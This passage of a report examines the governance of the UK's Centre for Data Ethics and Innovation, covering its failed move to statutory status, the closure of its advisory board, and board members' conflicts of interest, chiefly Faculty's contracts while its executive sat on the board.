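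In July an MP asked whether the government still meant to make the CDEI an independent statutory body. John Whittingdale neither confirmed nor withdrew the promise, replying that the government was considering the CDEI's future functions and that these would inform decisions on its status. The CDEI recorded that its board agreed in September to keep pursuing independence "in the medium term", but no legislation followed.

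### Board members among the questioners

Three weeks after that September meeting, Taylor appeared before a Lords committee that was following up an earlier inquiry into AI. The transcript, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), lists Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, among the members present. Both sat on the CDEI's board and had attended the September meeting, which Taylor chaired.

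Lord McFall, who chaired the hearing, opened it by pointing to members' declarations of interest. Neither Rock nor Croft mentioned the CDEI board, though Croft came close when he said he had "worked closely" with Taylor and another witness. They may have declared their seats in writing or at an earlier session that morning, as Lord Clement-Jones had done with his own interests. But someone reading only this transcript would not learn that two of the people questioning the CDEI's chair sat on its board and shared responsibility for its work. The CDEI's minutes on Faculty present a similar problem.

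The two members asked general questions. Rock asked whether regulation was keeping up with AI, and Croft asked about privacy and the public good. No one asked how well the CDEI was doing or raised its statutory footing. Taylor described work on bias, public attitudes to targeted advertising and ways to check that AI systems behave acceptably. On the number of public bodies in the field, he said the long-term arrangement would become clear over time.

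### How the board closed

Ministers made the board less independent when they remade it in 2021. The CDEI's new terms of reference described it as a "non-statutory expert committee" whose members the Secretary of State appointed. Disputes that members and staff could not settle went to a senior DCMS official and, if necessary, to the Secretary of State.

In early 2023 the CDEI moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the advisory board closed on 9 September. According to the CDEI's minutes, members told Whittingdale at the board's last meeting, on 5 September, they were worried about how the department would support the CDEI's work alongside its other priorities on AI.

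The government did not formally announce that it had disbanded the CDEI's advisory board. Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*, drawing on reporting by the news site Recorded Future, quoted a former senior CDEI official who remembered an early assumption that the CDEI would leave government or be put on a statutory footing. The official said its mission had become less clear under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, had suspected the board would close but said nobody consulted him.

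Croft, no longer a member, asked the government about the closure. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, answered that members' fixed terms had ended and that the CDEI would now draw on a wider pool of expertise from across the department, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). His answer does not explain why ministers let the board end, since the terms of reference allowed a one-year extension and ministers could have appointed replacements, as they had in 2021.

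The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had about 33 full-time equivalent staff in March 2024. DSIT later disbanded the unit as a separate directorate and divided its functions among other policy teams, according to the minister Ian Murray's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). If the CDEI had been a statutory body, ministers could not have ended it by reorganising a department.

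### Why companies had people on the board

By 2021 the government paid board members £10,800 a year for up to three days a month, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Remuneration information of the CDEI advisory board*, so most would need other work. The government could have recruited only academics, retired regulators and charity staff, but they would have known less about how companies were building and selling AI at the time.

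Members from industry also brought contacts. Edwina Dunn, the departing interim chair, recalled in *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023) that members had introduced staff to useful people and given "sometimes fairly robust" feedback from their own experience. Lawrence argued in the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that the problems were partly social and partly technical, so the CDEI needed people from industry as well as from universities, government and charities. Contacts mattered more because the CDEI could not compel anyone to help it. Taylor told MPs that he relied on banks and police forces being willing to work with him to test algorithms for bias.

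The same contacts could give companies influence over rules they would later have to follow. Members of the 2021 board sat in a personal capacity, yet the trade body techUK welcomed their appointment by saying it was "delighted to see member organisations represented", and named people from VMware, Twitter and Visa. A member can give honest advice and still see a proposed rule mainly from the point of view of the company that would have to pay to comply with it.

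Taylor recognised a related danger when Ford asked about taxing technology companies to pay for work on ethics. He had no firm view, but warned that a regulator could not do its job if its income depended on the industry thriving. The CDEI was not a regulator, and he was talking about funding rather than members' salaries. Still, an executive who advises on rules for their own industry has a similar reason to want it to thrive.

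A second danger is that a member's employer might win work from the CDEI. According to its minutes, the board agreed in March 2019 that members would suggest potential partners for the CDEI's reviews to Taylor. Partners were not necessarily paid suppliers, and there is no evidence that Sargeant suggested Faculty. But members who are asked to suggest partners will sometimes suggest their own organisations, and the board needs a rule for when one of those organisations later bids for a contract.

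### What was unusual about Sargeant's position

Having a technology executive on the board was normal for the CDEI. Its register of November 2022 lists nine members. Jessica Lennard worked for the payments company Visa, Martin Hosken for the software company VMware, and Rumman Chowdhury for Twitter. Jack Clark was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Hosken and Clark also declared shares in their companies, and Mimi Zou part-owned a company concerned with data-driven technology. All five could have gained or lost from the CDEI's advice, much as Sargeant could while he worked for Faculty.

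Sargeant's case differed because the CDEI paid Faculty for research and used it in a review that he had helped to steer. The register does not list suppliers, so there may have been similar contracts with the later members' employers, but none is known. The closest known case is Rock's, but the firm she advised ran only a communications workshop, which had much less to do with the substance of the CDEI's advice than Faculty's research on how to detect bias in algorithms.

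### What other rules would have changed

Two or three sentences in the minutes would have been enough to record Sargeant's job, the discussions he left and who took the decision. Anyone could then have checked Faculty's claim that he had recused himself. The record would have had to begin in the steering group in 2019. Rivals might still have suspected favouritism, but they would have had much less to complain about.

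The government has since published stricter conditions for another adviser with a link to Faculty. Matt Clifford, who became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025, owned shares in the company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed to:

- He would leave any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest.
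- He would take no part in any public sector procurement decision during his appointment.
- He would try to dispose of his Faculty shares as soon as reasonably possible, for no more than they were worth when he signed.

By February 2025 he had disposed of them all. If the first condition had applied to the CDEI board, Sargeant would have had to leave the room when Faculty presented its work in April 2020, whether or not the board had anything to decide. The condition on shares is harder to adapt to an executive, who would have to give up the job or the board seat.

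The CDEI could instead have refused to hire its board members' employers at all. That would have removed the conflict completely but excluded one of the four bidders, possibly the best one. Two of the first board's members also came from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Taylor told MPs that he was considering how to use its expertise in auditing algorithms. The CDEI could not have paid for that expertise under such a ban. A narrower rule, excluding an employer only from projects that its own executive helped to steer, would have suited this case better. Sargeant could have complied by staying out of the Bias Review's steering group, or Faculty by not bidding.

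Independent appointments would have done more to reduce ministers' influence over the CDEI than to prevent Sargeant's conflict of interest. A panel outside government might have chosen people more willing to criticise the government, but it could easily have chosen Sargeant too, given his experience.

Statutory status might have made this conflict harder to manage. Because the CDEI was not a separate legal entity, DCMS ran the competition and signed the contract, which kept the board somewhat removed from the choice of supplier. An independent CDEI would probably have bought its own research, using staff who answered to a board that included Sargeant. The Act would therefore have needed strict rules on members' interests. But legal powers to obtain information would have made the CDEI less dependent on industry's goodwill.

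The 2021 changes removed the board's control over spending. This reduced the chance that a member could influence a contract, but it also left the board with less authority over the CDEI's work.

### The questions about Faculty in 2025

Faculty kept winning government work after Sargeant left. In the three years to late 2024, it won about £45 million in public contracts, according to Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’*. The government awarded one of these contracts, to test advanced AI systems for its AI Safety Institute, without a competition. The official reason was that no other company had the expertise.

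Faculty had also helped Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the July 2024 election. In May and June 2024, while he was in opposition, it lent him a member of staff for one day a week, a donation he registered at £36,000, according to Parallel Parliament. In March 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that he had played no part in awarding "this contract", which officials had handled and which began five months before the election. Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025) lists the contract's value as £2,344,378.

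The timing is good evidence that Kyle did not award that contract. But the MP had asked about all decisions relating to Faculty, and Clark did not say whether Kyle had recused himself from any others. She gave the same reply to a companion question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025), about a contract awarded in November 2024, although the contract she described had begun that February. Either the MP had the date wrong or Clark was describing a different contract. Like Faculty's reply about Sargeant in 2020, her answer covered the choice of a supplier but did not explain the rest of the relationship. Sargeant had no known part in any of this.

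In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty for more than £740 million, and Marc Warner was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty is now a subsidiary of a much larger company, so if a rule against hiring an adviser's employer covered the whole group, it would exclude far more than one AI firm. Officials checking an adviser's interests would have to look for both Accenture and Faculty.
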